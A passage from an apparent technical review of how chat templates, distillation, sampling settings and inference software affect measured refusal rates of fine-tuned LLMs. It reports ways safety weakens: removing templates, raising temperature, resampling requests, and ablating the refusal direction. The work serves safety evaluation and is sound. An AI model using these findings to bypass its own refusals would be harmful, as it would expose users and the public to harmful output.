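Before safety training, the chat template made almost no difference to the average scores of the two DeepSeek models. After training, removing the template lowered the 7B model's average score by 12.8 points and the 14B model's by 7.5. The training therefore created a dependence on the template that the parent models did not have. For the 7B model, the measured improvement from training was 43.8 points with the template but only 32.2 without it.

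Qwen3-4B already depended on its template before this extra training. Removing the template lowered measured safety by about 14 to 16 points throughout, but the relative effect grew. Removal multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 1.8 for the parent and by 4.9 for the derivative.

Removing the template does not always make a model less safe. On one of the three sets, StrongReject, the untrained 14B model had an ASR of 49.5 percent with its template and 36.4 percent without it. Liu and colleagues also tracked the gap during reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. The gap grew quickly in the first 40 steps and then narrowed, while refusals of harmless requests kept rising. They conclude that a model first learns to connect the template with refusing and later to react to alarming words.

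### Distillation in matched and crossed templates

The study of distillation that supplied the four scores for Llama 3.2 3B goes further than that example. Budathoki and colleagues used three pairs of models, with a larger one as teacher and a smaller one as student: Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B and 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 3B. The students had already gone through alignment training. They then learned from about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers, by minimising

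$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reference}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first term is large when the student gives the reference answer a low probability. The second measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. In the main experiment, the teacher and student receive the instructions in the same format, either chat or plain.

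The next table gives the weights effect of distillation in percentage points.

| Student | Distilled in | HarmBench, chat test | HarmBench, plain test | SORRY-Bench, chat test | SORRY-Bench, plain test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Chat | +27.57 | +7.12 | +4.14 | +19.24 |
| Llama | Plain | +17.63 | −2.13 | +0.64 | +15.46 |
| Gemma | Chat | +8.00 | +9.81 | +35.32 | +51.59 |
| Gemma | Plain | +2.69 | +17.06 | +3.14 | +21.07 |
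| Qwen | Chat | +13.12 | +4.62 | +4.70 | +9.17 |
| Qwen | Plain | +0.12 | +4.50 | −1.36 | +12.73 |

In every chat-format test, the student distilled in chat format lost more safety than the one distilled in plain format. Budathoki and colleagues therefore suggest distilling in plain format and deploying in chat format, which is close to the advice to tune without a safety prompt and test with one. The same caution applies here, because part of the apparent benefit of plain-format distillation comes from the standard test using chat format, where the training did less damage. Qwen's plain-format student looks unchanged in chat format on both sets of requests, but in plain format it is 12.73 points less safe on SORRY-Bench. Gemma's is about 3 points less safe on either set in chat format, and 17 and 21 points less safe in plain format.

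Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and student different templates to find out whether the teacher's or the student's template causes the loss. All scores in the following table are ASRs from chat-format tests.

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | No distillation | 12.18 | 26.72 | 11.56 | 16.04 |
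| Plain | Plain | 29.81 | 27.36 | 14.25 | 19.18 |
| Plain | Chat | 11.44 | 26.36 | 12.50 | 16.90 |
| Chat | Plain | 13.44 | 28.33 | 12.75 | 18.33 |
| Chat | Chat | 39.75 | 30.86 | 19.56 | 51.36 |

They conclude that the student's template matters most, because using the chat format for only the student always raises the ASR slightly above the parent's, while using it for only the teacher has no consistent effect. But the ASRs of these two kinds of student differ by at most 2 points, and on HarmBench the standard error of such a difference is about 1.2 points even if all answers are independent.

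The larger numbers do not fit the claim. Switching Llama's student from plain to chat format lowers its HarmBench score by 16 points if the teacher reads plain text and raises it by 28 if the teacher reads chat format. Switching the teacher has nearly the same effects, −18 and +26 points. For this model and test, whether the templates match predicts the loss of safety much better than either template alone. For Gemma on SORRY-Bench, safety falls seriously only when both teacher and student use chat templates. Students whose format differed from the teacher's were scored only on safety, so they may have stayed safe because the mismatch made them learn less from the teacher.

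Llama's score of 29.81 with two plain templates may be an outlier. Budathoki and colleagues repeated the distillation with two other training objectives, which measure the distance between teacher and student differently. With plain templates, Llama then scored 12.56 and 12.50 percent on HarmBench, about the same as the parent. With chat templates it scored 26.63 and 26.38, still far above the parent but 13 points below the 39.75 of the main experiment. The harm from matched chat templates in Llama therefore replicates, but its size depends on the training objective, and the harm from matched plain templates may not be real. The 30-point gap in the earlier worked example uses the 39.75 figure, so its size also depends on the objective.

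Mixing the two formats within one training set gave similar results. Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.18 percent with no chat-format examples to 38.94 percent with half in chat format and 51.36 percent with all of them. Llama's ASR on HarmBench fell from 29.81 to 23.06 percent, then rose to 39.75 percent. That drop contradicts the paper's claim that mixing never brings the ASR below the level of purely plain training. In both models, putting half the examples in chat format produced most of the gain in ordinary usefulness, measured by overlap with reference answers.

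### Which part of the template matters

A template can also be damaged rather than missing. Budathoki and colleagues removed parts of it at test time and measured the HarmBench ASR again. They dropped the tokens that mark the start of the text and the end of each turn in one condition, the role markers in another, and everything except the raw request in a third. The derivatives below are the students distilled in chat format.

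| Model | Full chat format | No start or end tokens | No role markers | Raw request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama parent | 12.18 | 16.38 | 22.31 | 35.69 |
| Llama derivative | 39.75 | 25.75 | 24.75 | 39.81 |
| Gemma parent | 11.56 | 15.69 | 17.81 | 14.50 |
| Gemma derivative | 19.56 | 23.38 | 26.00 | 17.00 |
| Qwen parent | 17.69 | 32.44 | 48.75 | 32.13 |
| Qwen derivative | 30.81 | 38.44 | 45.75 | 32.75 |

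Removing part of a chat template can make a model less safe than removing all of it. Qwen's parent fulfils 49 percent of the requests when only its role markers are missing, but 32 percent when the whole template is. Dropping the start and end tokens makes Llama's parent less safe and its derivative much safer. If a conversion tool dropped those tokens for both models without raising an error, the weights effect would shrink from 27.57 points to 9.37.

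Testing on the raw request nearly closes the safety gap between parent and derivative, leaving 4.12 points for Llama, 2.50 for Gemma and 0.62 for Qwen. The Llama and Qwen parents lose so much safety without a template that they score almost as badly as their derivatives, so the small gap does not mean that the derivatives are safe. The Gemma derivative does slightly better on raw requests than in full chat format.

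Using another model's chat template can weaken safety much less than using no template. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *ChatBug* that Llama 3 8B fulfilled none of the harmful requests with its own template, at most 1.5 percent with other models' templates, and half without any control tokens. The model evidently did not need its own exact markers to refuse. Noting that a derivative ran "without the right template" is therefore not enough, since the score can depend on what was used instead.

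### Why would a template affect refusal?

Budathoki and colleagues propose that alignment training ties refusal to the role markers, especially the point where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Harmless training in chat format then weakens this tie by pairing those markers with compliance thousands of times. Under a related account, alignment mainly changes the probabilities of the first few answer tokens, so a model that begins with "Sorry" goes on to refuse. Those tokens come directly after the end of the template.

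Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked for this tie inside six aligned models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They focused on the template tokens after the user's message, because language models process text from left to right, so tokens before the message cannot carry information about it. When a request was harmful, many of the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, shifted from the request to these template tokens. They then replaced parts of the model's internal state with the state from a harmless request. Doing this at the template tokens made the model much more likely to begin complying than doing it at the request's own tokens.

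This is good evidence that those models use the end of the template to determine whether to refuse, but it does not establish what happens when the template is missing. The last tokens of any input are a natural place to collect information, so a model without a template might use the end of the request instead. Gemma's parent seems able to do so, since it fulfils only 14.50 percent of raw requests.

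Liu and colleagues trained a model to give the same safe answer when it could not attend to the template tokens. For the 7B DeepSeek model, adding this step to the fine-tuning reduced the average loss in measured safety from removing the template from 12.8 points to 4.8. The loss was 14.4 points when they used only another component of their method, which teaches the model that alarming words can occur in harmless requests. The step aimed at template dependence would probably have helped less if removing the template had merely confused the model in some general way.

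Budathoki and colleagues looked instead at the refusal direction, a line in the space of a model's internal activations along which harmful and harmless requests differ. With $\bar{h}$ as the average activation for each kind of request, the direction is

$$r = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

After distillation in chat format, the cosine similarity between each student's direction and its parent's was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. After distillation in plain format, the similarities were 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97. Chat-format distillation also brought harmful and harmless requests closer together along each student's own direction, by 52 percent for Gemma, 30 percent for Qwen and 9 percent for Llama.

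These figures fit the proposed mechanism, but the researchers measured every direction in chat format. A similarity of 0.99 therefore shows that plain-format distillation left the model's chat-format activations almost unchanged. It doesn't show how activations changed in plain format, where the same students lost up to 21 points of safety. The size of the change in direction also corresponds poorly to the size of the safety loss. Llama's plain-format student kept a similarity of 0.97 while its HarmBench ASR rose by 17.63 points, although that rise may be the outlier mentioned above. Among the chat-format students, Llama's direction moved least, yet its HarmBench ASR rose most.

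A small experiment on 40 harmful requests tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Removing it from the chat-format students raised the ASR from 25 to 62.5 percent for Gemma and from 20 to 55 percent for Qwen. Llama's ASR fell from 35 to 20 percent, but 9 of its 40 answers became repetitive or drifted off topic, and the judge counted those as safe. Adding the parent's direction to the plain-format students lowered the ASR in all three families, by 3 to 5 answers out of 40 in each. The direction is clearly involved in refusal, but to show that its rotation caused the loss of safety, the researchers would have to restore the parent's direction in the chat-format students, and they did not report that test.

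The plain-format tests are the strongest evidence that refusal does not depend on role markers alone. These tests contain no role markers, yet every student distilled in chat format was less safe on them than its parent. On SORRY-Bench, all three families lost more safety in plain format than in chat format. Training on harmless data must therefore also weaken something that works without the markers. The token removals support this conclusion, because no single component of the template accounts for the loss in all three families.

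Similarity between training sets is another possible explanation. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that harmless data weakens a model's safeguards more when the model represents it similarly to its alignment training data. Chat formatting could contribute to that similarity, since alignment data usually uses the same template. The two explanations then predict the same result for most of the experiments above. Varying the content and format of the harmless data independently would distinguish them. If the safeguards are tied to the markers, chat-formatted data should weaken them whatever its content, whereas the similarity explanation predicts that dissimilar content does little harm even in chat format.

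## Can sampling settings create or hide a safety difference?

Two models given identical text through the same template can still get safety scores that are not comparable, because the program may sample their answers differently.

### An invented example with two words

Take the refusing and the compliant first word from the earlier temperature example again, and suppose that the choice between them decides how the whole answer goes. In an invented parent, the refusing word's logit is 2 higher than the compliant word's, and fine-tuning has reduced this gap to 1 in the derivative. For a gap $g$ and a temperature $T$, the probability of a compliant answer is

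$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g/T}}$$

The table gives the resulting scores in percent, assuming that the program applies the temperature before top-p.

| Setting | Parent (gap 2) | Derivative (gap 1) | Weights effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (temperature 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 5.4 | 19.3 | +13.9 |
| Temperature 1 | 11.9 | 26.9 | +15.0 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 19.3 | +19.3 |
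| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.7, any harmful answer in ten | 42.8 | 88.3 | +45.5 |

Fine-tuning halved the gap, but greedy decoding hides this because the refusing word is still the most likely in both models. A greedy score changes only when the gap crosses zero, and then it can exaggerate the change. If training moved the gap from 0.1 to −0.1, the greedy score would jump from 0 to 100 percent, while the score at temperature 1 would rise only from 47.5 to 52.5 percent.

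Testing models at different temperatures can create an apparent safety difference between models with identical weights. If a tester runs the parent at 0.7 and an exact copy at 1, the copy looks 6.5 points less safe. Different temperatures can also hide a real difference, because the derivative at 0.5 complies exactly as often as the parent at 1.

A higher temperature can make harmful answers more or less likely. In the two-word case, it pulls every probability towards one half. If the gap favours compliance by 2, the model complies every time under greedy decoding and 88.1 percent of the time at temperature 1. Most test sets contain some requests where the gap favours compliance and others where it favours refusal, so the overall attack success rate (ASR) can rise, fall or stay the same.

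Top-p removes the compliant word when the refusing word's probability alone reaches the top-p value. At temperature 0.7, the parent's refusing word has a probability of 94.6 percent, so a top-p of 0.9 removes the compliant word and a top-p of 0.95 keeps it. The derivative's refusing word has a probability of 80.7 percent, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps the compliant word and a top-p of 0.8 removes it. A program that applied a top-p of 0.9 before the temperature would keep the parent's compliant word, because the refusing word's probability is only 88.1 percent before the temperature is applied. Top-k has less effect here. A *k* of 20 or more keeps both words, and a *k* of 1 is the same as greedy decoding.

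The last row uses a different scoring rule, which counts a request as fulfilled if any of $k$ answers is harmful. If the answers are independent, this happens with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so sampling ten answers raises the parent's score from 5.4 percent to about 43 percent. Averaging over the ten answers would leave the score at 5.4 percent and make it more precise. A majority vote over five answers per request would lower the parent's score to 0.1 percent and the derivative's to 5.3 percent.

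### Repeated training and repeated tests

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much such choices matter for real derivatives. They fine-tuned two parents, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each combination with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, which produced 100 checkpoints. A control experiment added 50 more. The models answered the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench at temperature 0 and at temperature 0.7 with a min-p of 0.1.

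Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests in every combination, but by an amount that depended on the seed. The widest range was 0.73 to 0.82, for Llama trained on Dolly for four passes. Some of this range may come from random token sampling during the test. With 440 requests, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of up to 2 points, so five scores from one model could easily span 4 points. Either way, a tester with one derivative and one run could not tell whether a 9-point improvement was due to chance.

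The researchers also tested individual models five times each at temperature 0.7. Scores generally varied more between runs for fine-tuned models than for their parents. When a user asked for abuse of Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user in one answer and wrote abuse in another. The invented example suggests a reason. An answer is hardest to predict when refusal and compliance are equally likely, and fine-tuning can move a model closer to that point.

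Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. The Llama models always had a higher average score at 0.7, but the increase was small, and the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a researcher using a single seed might have found the opposite. The min-p setting of 0.1 may have kept the effect small. In the invented example at temperature 0.7, this setting would remove the parent's compliant word but keep the derivative's.

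As a control, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. These derivatives were much less harmful than the ones trained on the original answers. With Dolly's questions, the model became safer after one pass but ended up slightly less safe than the parent. The procedure itself, including compressing the weights to four bits, therefore explains little of the damage. Other researchers could use the same control to check whether their training and testing setup creates a gap without any new content.

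The parents may not have been instruction-tuned. The paper says they were, but it links to the repositories for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, not to the versions with "Instruct" in their names. If those were the models used, the parents may have fulfilled few requests partly because they had not learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning on human answers would then have taught them to answer questions in general, which training on their own answers would not have done, so the control cannot rule out this explanation. The findings about seeds and repeated tests do not depend on which versions were used.

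A smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the opposite result, with derivatives fulfilling fewer harmful requests than the parent. Results again varied widely between seeds. OpenAI's training log showed that the company checked each new model against its usage policies. Fraser and colleagues suspect there were additional safety measures during training or use, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the service around them.

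### How many answers per request?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, sampling five answers to each request at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label.

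| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Gemma and Llama look equally stable at temperature 0, but at 1.0 Llama's label changes on almost twice as many requests as Gemma's. Many of these changes are between refusal and partial compliance. Across all temperatures, labels change on 24.9 percent of requests on average, or 11.4 percent if partial compliance counts as refusal.

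The changes at temperature 0 come partly from the inference software and partly from the judge. In 9 of the 81 Qwen 2.5 requests whose labels changed at temperature 0, the judge gave five identical answers inconsistent labels. That judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0, so a tester needs to set and report the judge's sampling settings as well as the model's.

Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, because a single answer from Llama matched the majority label of all 20 answers only 92.5 percent of the time. This is good advice for finding out which requests a model usually refuses. For an overall ASR, one random answer per request is already right on average, because answers that are worse than usual for some requests are balanced by better ones for others. More answers make the estimate less noisy, but replacing them with a majority label would discard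 the rare harmful ones.

Safety tests need repeating even with greedy decoding. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried several training methods to make VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, safer. The version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, was 3.0 points less safe than the original in one greedy test, but 5.5 points safer in another that used the same checkpoints and the same recorded settings. The researchers then sampled eight answers to each of 200 requests at temperature 0.6. The difference was −0.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.9 to +1.6. In this case, averaging over sampled answers was more informative than using greedy decoding.

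### Counting any harmful answer

A misuser can ask the same question repeatedly, so an assessor may care about the chance of at least one harmful answer. The formula in the invented example overstates this chance for a real test set because it assumes that every request carries the same risk. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, sampled ten answers to every request that a model had refused under greedy decoding. For Qwen2.5 7B at temperature 1, about 5.5 percent of single answers were no longer coherent refusals. If every request carried that same risk, 43 percent of requests would get at least one non-refusal in ten tries. The actual figure was 17.2 percent, because most requests almost never got a non-refusal and a few got one often.

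Converting a single-answer score into an any-of-ten score therefore requires the results for each request. These percentages also include some harmless requests that the model had refused, so they measure lost refusals rather than harm.

The scoring rule can change which model looks safer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled five answers to each of 60 harmful requests from several reasoning models, then reported both the average share of safe answers and the share of requests with five safe answers. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B gave safe answers 58.0 percent of the time, compared with 53.0 percent for Sky-T1, another model derived from Qwen. But it gave five safe answers to only 26.7 percent of the requests, compared with 33.3 percent for Sky-T1. The second difference amounts to four requests, so the reversal could be chance. Switching from the first measure to the second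 has a much larger effect, more than halving the DeepSeek model's safety score.

### Temperature in real models

Most of the evidence links higher temperatures to weaker refusal, though the effect is often small within the usual range. Howard and colleagues found that, on one set of requests, Qwen3.8 27B kept 94.5 percent of its refusals under greedy decoding at temperature 1 and 84.0 percent at temperature 2, a setting few people would use. Latif and colleagues report that OLMo 3 7B's share of unsafe answers stayed broadly stable up to temperature 1 and rose moderately at higher temperatures, until the text became incoherent.

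Reasoning models may be more sensitive to temperature. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, Jiang and colleagues found that the share of requests with five safe answers fell from 30 percent to less than 20 percent as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k made little difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two safety-trained reasoning models. On one set of disguised requests, their attack success rate rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8, and top-p and top-k had milder effects. Developers who test a safety-trained derivative only at a low temperature could miss this rise.

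Larsen found an exception. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0 percent, even though labels became less stable as the temperature rose. He suggests that the answers may have become less coherent. Some requests that usually got compliant answers at low temperatures may also have been refused more often at 1.0, as expected from the two-word example.

Incoherent text is a serious problem at higher temperatures, where trimming settings matter a great deal. With Llama 3.1 8B at its default top-p of 0.9, Howard and colleagues got degenerate text in 70.5 percent of answers at temperature 1.5 and in nearly all answers at temperature 2. They had to switch to another trimming method to test the model. A judge who marked the degenerate answers as harmless would have concluded that Llama became safer as the temperature rose.

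### Limits on output length

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may write. Howard and colleagues allowed 128, Larsen 512, and Latif and colleagues 8,192 in their test with eight answers per request. A refusal usually fits within any of these limits, but a short limit can cut off a harmful answer before it contains anything useful, and the judge may then mark it as safe. Jiang and colleagues found that the unsafe answers of reasoning models tend to be longer than the safe ones, so a limit would cut off unsafe answers more often.

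The problem is worse when the derivative reasons before answering and its parent does not, because the derivative can use up its tokens on reasoning and never reach an answer. In a broader comparison of nine models, Latif and colleagues recorded a final answer from VibeThinker-3B for only 63.8 percent of requests on one test set, compared with at least 94 percent for every other model. Of the answers it gave, 18.3 percent were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower that figure to 11.7 percent. Neither figure shows how safe the missing answers would have been, so a comparison should report missing answers separately.

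### When recommended settings differ

A tester who follows each developer's recommendations can get different settings for parent and derivative. For example, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Jiang and colleagues list a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for the derivative, while *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how the grammatical form of a request affects safety, lists 0.6 and 0.90 for the Llama 3 family. That difference is probably minor, because top-p mattered little in the tests of reasoning models.

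Larger differences exist between related models. According to *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next-80B defaults to a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, and the Thinking version defaults to 0.6 and 0.95. The invented derivative would comply 0 percent of the time with the Instruct settings and 15.9 percent with the Thinking settings, the opposite of what a tester would expect from the temperatures alone.

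Missing recommended settings can matter more than differing ones. *Mood Matters* runs model families without recommended settings at a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p limit. If an uploader leaves out the settings file, a tester who follows the same rule will run the derivative at those settings and a Llama parent at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.90. In the invented example, the parent would then score 0 percent and an exact copy of it would score 11.9 percent.

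Studies choose sampling settings in different ways. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* uses each model's defaults, which suits a comparison of models as people download them. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) runs all 18 of its models at temperature 0 to separate their decisions from sampling noise. It cites jailbreak research in which changing only the decoding settings greatly changed the safety scores of open models. Using temperature 0 gives every model the same setting, but it measures only the most likely answer, and most users see answers sampled at higher temperatures. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) uses the recommended settings for open models and greedy decoding for closed models without recommendations. It keeps each model's settings constant across test conditions, so comparisons within a model are sound, but a gap between an open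 and a closed model could partly reflect the settings.

Testers cannot always match the two models' sampling settings. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) sets the temperature to 0 where it can, but some of the commercial services it tests do not let users control the temperature. If the parent is available only through such a service, a tester can still run the derivative at several temperatures. If the derivative gives more harmful answers than the parent at every plausible temperature, a temperature mismatch cannot explain the gap.

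## Does the software that runs the model change how safely it behaves?

Two inference engines can produce different answers even with the same weights, the same fully formatted prompt and greedy decoding. Rounding causes some of these differences, and preventing them usually slows inference. Engine defaults, template handling and different weight files also cause differences, but a tester can correct those.

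### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits and round whatever does not fit, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the 16-bit format FP16, the numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,049 cannot be stored and is rounded to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 and then adding another 1 therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two ones together first gives 2,050.

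Running a language model involves sums of thousands of products, and engines divide this work among a GPU's processors in different ways. Pape and colleagues identified several features that change the order or precision of the arithmetic. One is prefix caching, which stores results for the start of a prompt so that later requests can reuse them. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of the sums. Another is that llama.cpp and Ollama add up intermediate products in 32 bits instead of 16. When the researchers compared the engines layer by layer, they found that small differences accumulated through the network up to the logits, rather than coming from any single layer.

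Most of these differences have no visible effect. If the refusing word's logit is 2 higher than the compliant word's, a rounding difference of 0.01 cannot change the choice under greedy decoding, and at temperature 1 it changes the probability of compliance by about 0.1 percentage points. But if the logits are only 0.005 apart, the same difference can reverse their order. Two tokens can also have exactly the same logit after rounding. PyTorch, the library that Hugging Face's Transformers runs on, then picks the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, while the engine LMDeploy picks one arbitrarily.

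Once one token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts. Longer answers have more chances to diverge. If every token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing (an invented figure), a 50-token refusal would change 5 percent of the time and a 2,000-token chain of reasoning 86 percent of the time. Pape and colleagues also found larger numerical differences in reasoning models before the texts diverged, so length is not the only reason these models are more sensitive.

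A change in wording seldom means a change in safety. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention backend, the part of an engine that computes how each token draws on earlier ones. This altered the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. That count would include refusals that were only reworded, so it provides little evidence about harm.

### How much of the gap between engines is rounding?

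Pape and colleagues ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines, with Transformers as the reference. Every model ran in FP16 on the same kind of GPU, one request at a time, with greedy decoding. They applied the chat template outside the engines so that each engine started from the same string, and they repeated every test with twelve seeds.

The table shows average results, in percent, for two of the models. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems that Lyu and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The harmful requests come from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark.

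| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K accuracy | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, GSM8K accuracy | Llama, ASR | DeepSeek, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 84.23 | 78.47 | 2.0 | 48.9 |
| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 78.24 | 2.0 | 48.2 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 73.54 | 2.0 | 47.3 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 61.87 | 2.0 | 42.9 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 78.24 | 2.0 | 47.1 |
| vLLM | 83.85 | 78.32 | 2.0 | 51.8 |

On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model's accuracy varies by 16.6 points between engines, but the four engines other than Ollama and LMDeploy agree to within a quarter of a point. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token and a repetition penalty of 1.1. Removing the token raised the model's accuracy by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.67. LMDeploy also inserted the extra token for this model, and removing it brought accuracy to 78.24 percent, the same as llama.cpp's. Almost all of the 16.6-point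 spread therefore comes from defaults that a tester can correct.

The two Ollama corrections add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap. Pape and colleagues measured the corrections separately, so the effects probably overlap, as those of the template and the new weights did in the earlier Llama example.

Rounding alone has smaller effects, but they can still matter in a close comparison. Qwen3 4B's template has no start-of-text token, and Ollama's repetition penalty did not change the model's overall accuracy. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, still ranged from 34.81 to 38.89 percent across engines, a difference of about eight questions. Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by five questions with Transformers but lost by one with LMDeploy.

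The difference in overall scores also understates how many individual answers change. The DeepSeek model gave different answers with Ollama and Transformers to 27 percent of the mathematics problems, although its accuracy differed by only 16.6 points. It must therefore have got some problems wrong with Transformers that it got right, or wrong in a different way, with Ollama.

### Does the engine change the attack success rate?

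For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2 percent with every engine. For the DeepSeek model, it ranged from 42.9 percent with Ollama to 51.8 percent with vLLM. If a tester ran the DeepSeek model in Ollama and an exact copy in vLLM, the copy would look less safe, with an ASR 8.9 percentage points higher.

It is unclear how much of this spread comes from rounding, because Pape and colleagues traced causes only on mathematics and science questions, not on harmful requests. Ollama is the outlier here too, and without it the spread falls to 4.7 points. Its lower ASR may not mean that the model refused more often. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's outputs averaged over 9,000 tokens fewer in Ollama than in Transformers. If the extra token and the penalty also disrupted its answers to harmful requests, the judge may have marked poor or unfinished answers as harmless.

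Some of the remaining 4.7 points may be noise. With Transformers, the ASR had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across twelve seeds, while the GSM8K score was the same for every seed. The model's greedy answers should not depend on the seed, so some of the variation in ASR probably comes from the judge.

Llama's stability could mean that models that refuse firmly keep refusing when the engine changes. Fine-tuning that weakens refusal would then make a derivative more sensitive to the engine than its parent, so the effect of the weights would depend on the engine. But Llama and the DeepSeek model are not parent and derivative, and they differ in whether they reason before answering. Testing this would require running one parent and its derivative on several engines.

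Readers often cannot find out which engine a published comparison used, even when the paper comes with code. Pape and colleagues found 6,098 GitHub repositories among the papers they surveyed. Of these, 460 were deleted, were empty or contained only documentation, and another 1,778 did not specify the software environment.

### Wrappers, weight files and hidden defaults

*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, August 2026) compared five ways of running three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It tested factual knowledge and social bias, not refusal, so its results can show that software matters but not how much it would change an attack success rate (ASR). The baseline called the Transformers library directly. Under greedy decoding, Hugging Face's own wrapper around Transformers changed nothing. LangChain, a framework for building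 applications, ran the same copy of the model in memory but handled the prompt differently, which changed Llama 3.2 1B's scores by 4.9 points on average.

Running the same model in Ollama moved its scores by 5.5 points, but Ollama also loaded a 16-bit GGUF version of the weights from its own registry, while the other four setups read the weights the developers published on Hugging Face. Masoudian and colleagues argue that this difference is one of the drawbacks of choosing Ollama. That is reasonable for a user deciding which program to install, but a tester who wants to hold the weights fixed cannot attribute all 5.5 points to the software. The file format alone is unlikely to explain the change, because Pape and colleagues also gave llama.cpp a 16-bit GGUF file, and its mathematics scores were almost the same as those of Transformers.

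With vLLM, the scores for Llama and Gemma hardly moved, but Qwen2.5 1.5B's moved by 2.5 points on average. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to vLLM's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU. The gap could also come from the repetition penalty, which, according to their list of defaults, is 1.1 for the Qwen model in Transformers and 1.0 in vLLM. The paper does not list the penalty among the settings fixed for greedy decoding. For Llama and Gemma, which showed almost no gap, the default is 1.0 in both programs.

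A separate sampling test, which set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere, gives mixed evidence. The Qwen model's average difference from the baseline on factual questions, across all four alternatives, was 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 under greedy decoding. But across the three models, vLLM still differed significantly from Transformers in 12 of 33 comparisons, up from 10. The penalty may explain only part of Qwen's gap. Repeating the greedy test with the same penalty everywhere would show how much it explains.

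The default limit on answer length, from the same list, could distort a safety test much more. If the tester sets no limit, vLLM's sampling parameters stop an answer after 16 new tokens and Transformers stops after 20, while Ollama has no limit. Limits that short would cut off almost any harmful answer, so a parent model run in vLLM could appear almost perfectly safe compared with an identical copy run in Ollama. Verma found a large effect of this kind in mathematics, where Qwen3 8B solved 0.08 percent of the GSM8K problems with a limit of 8 tokens and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024.

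### How often does batching change a refusal?

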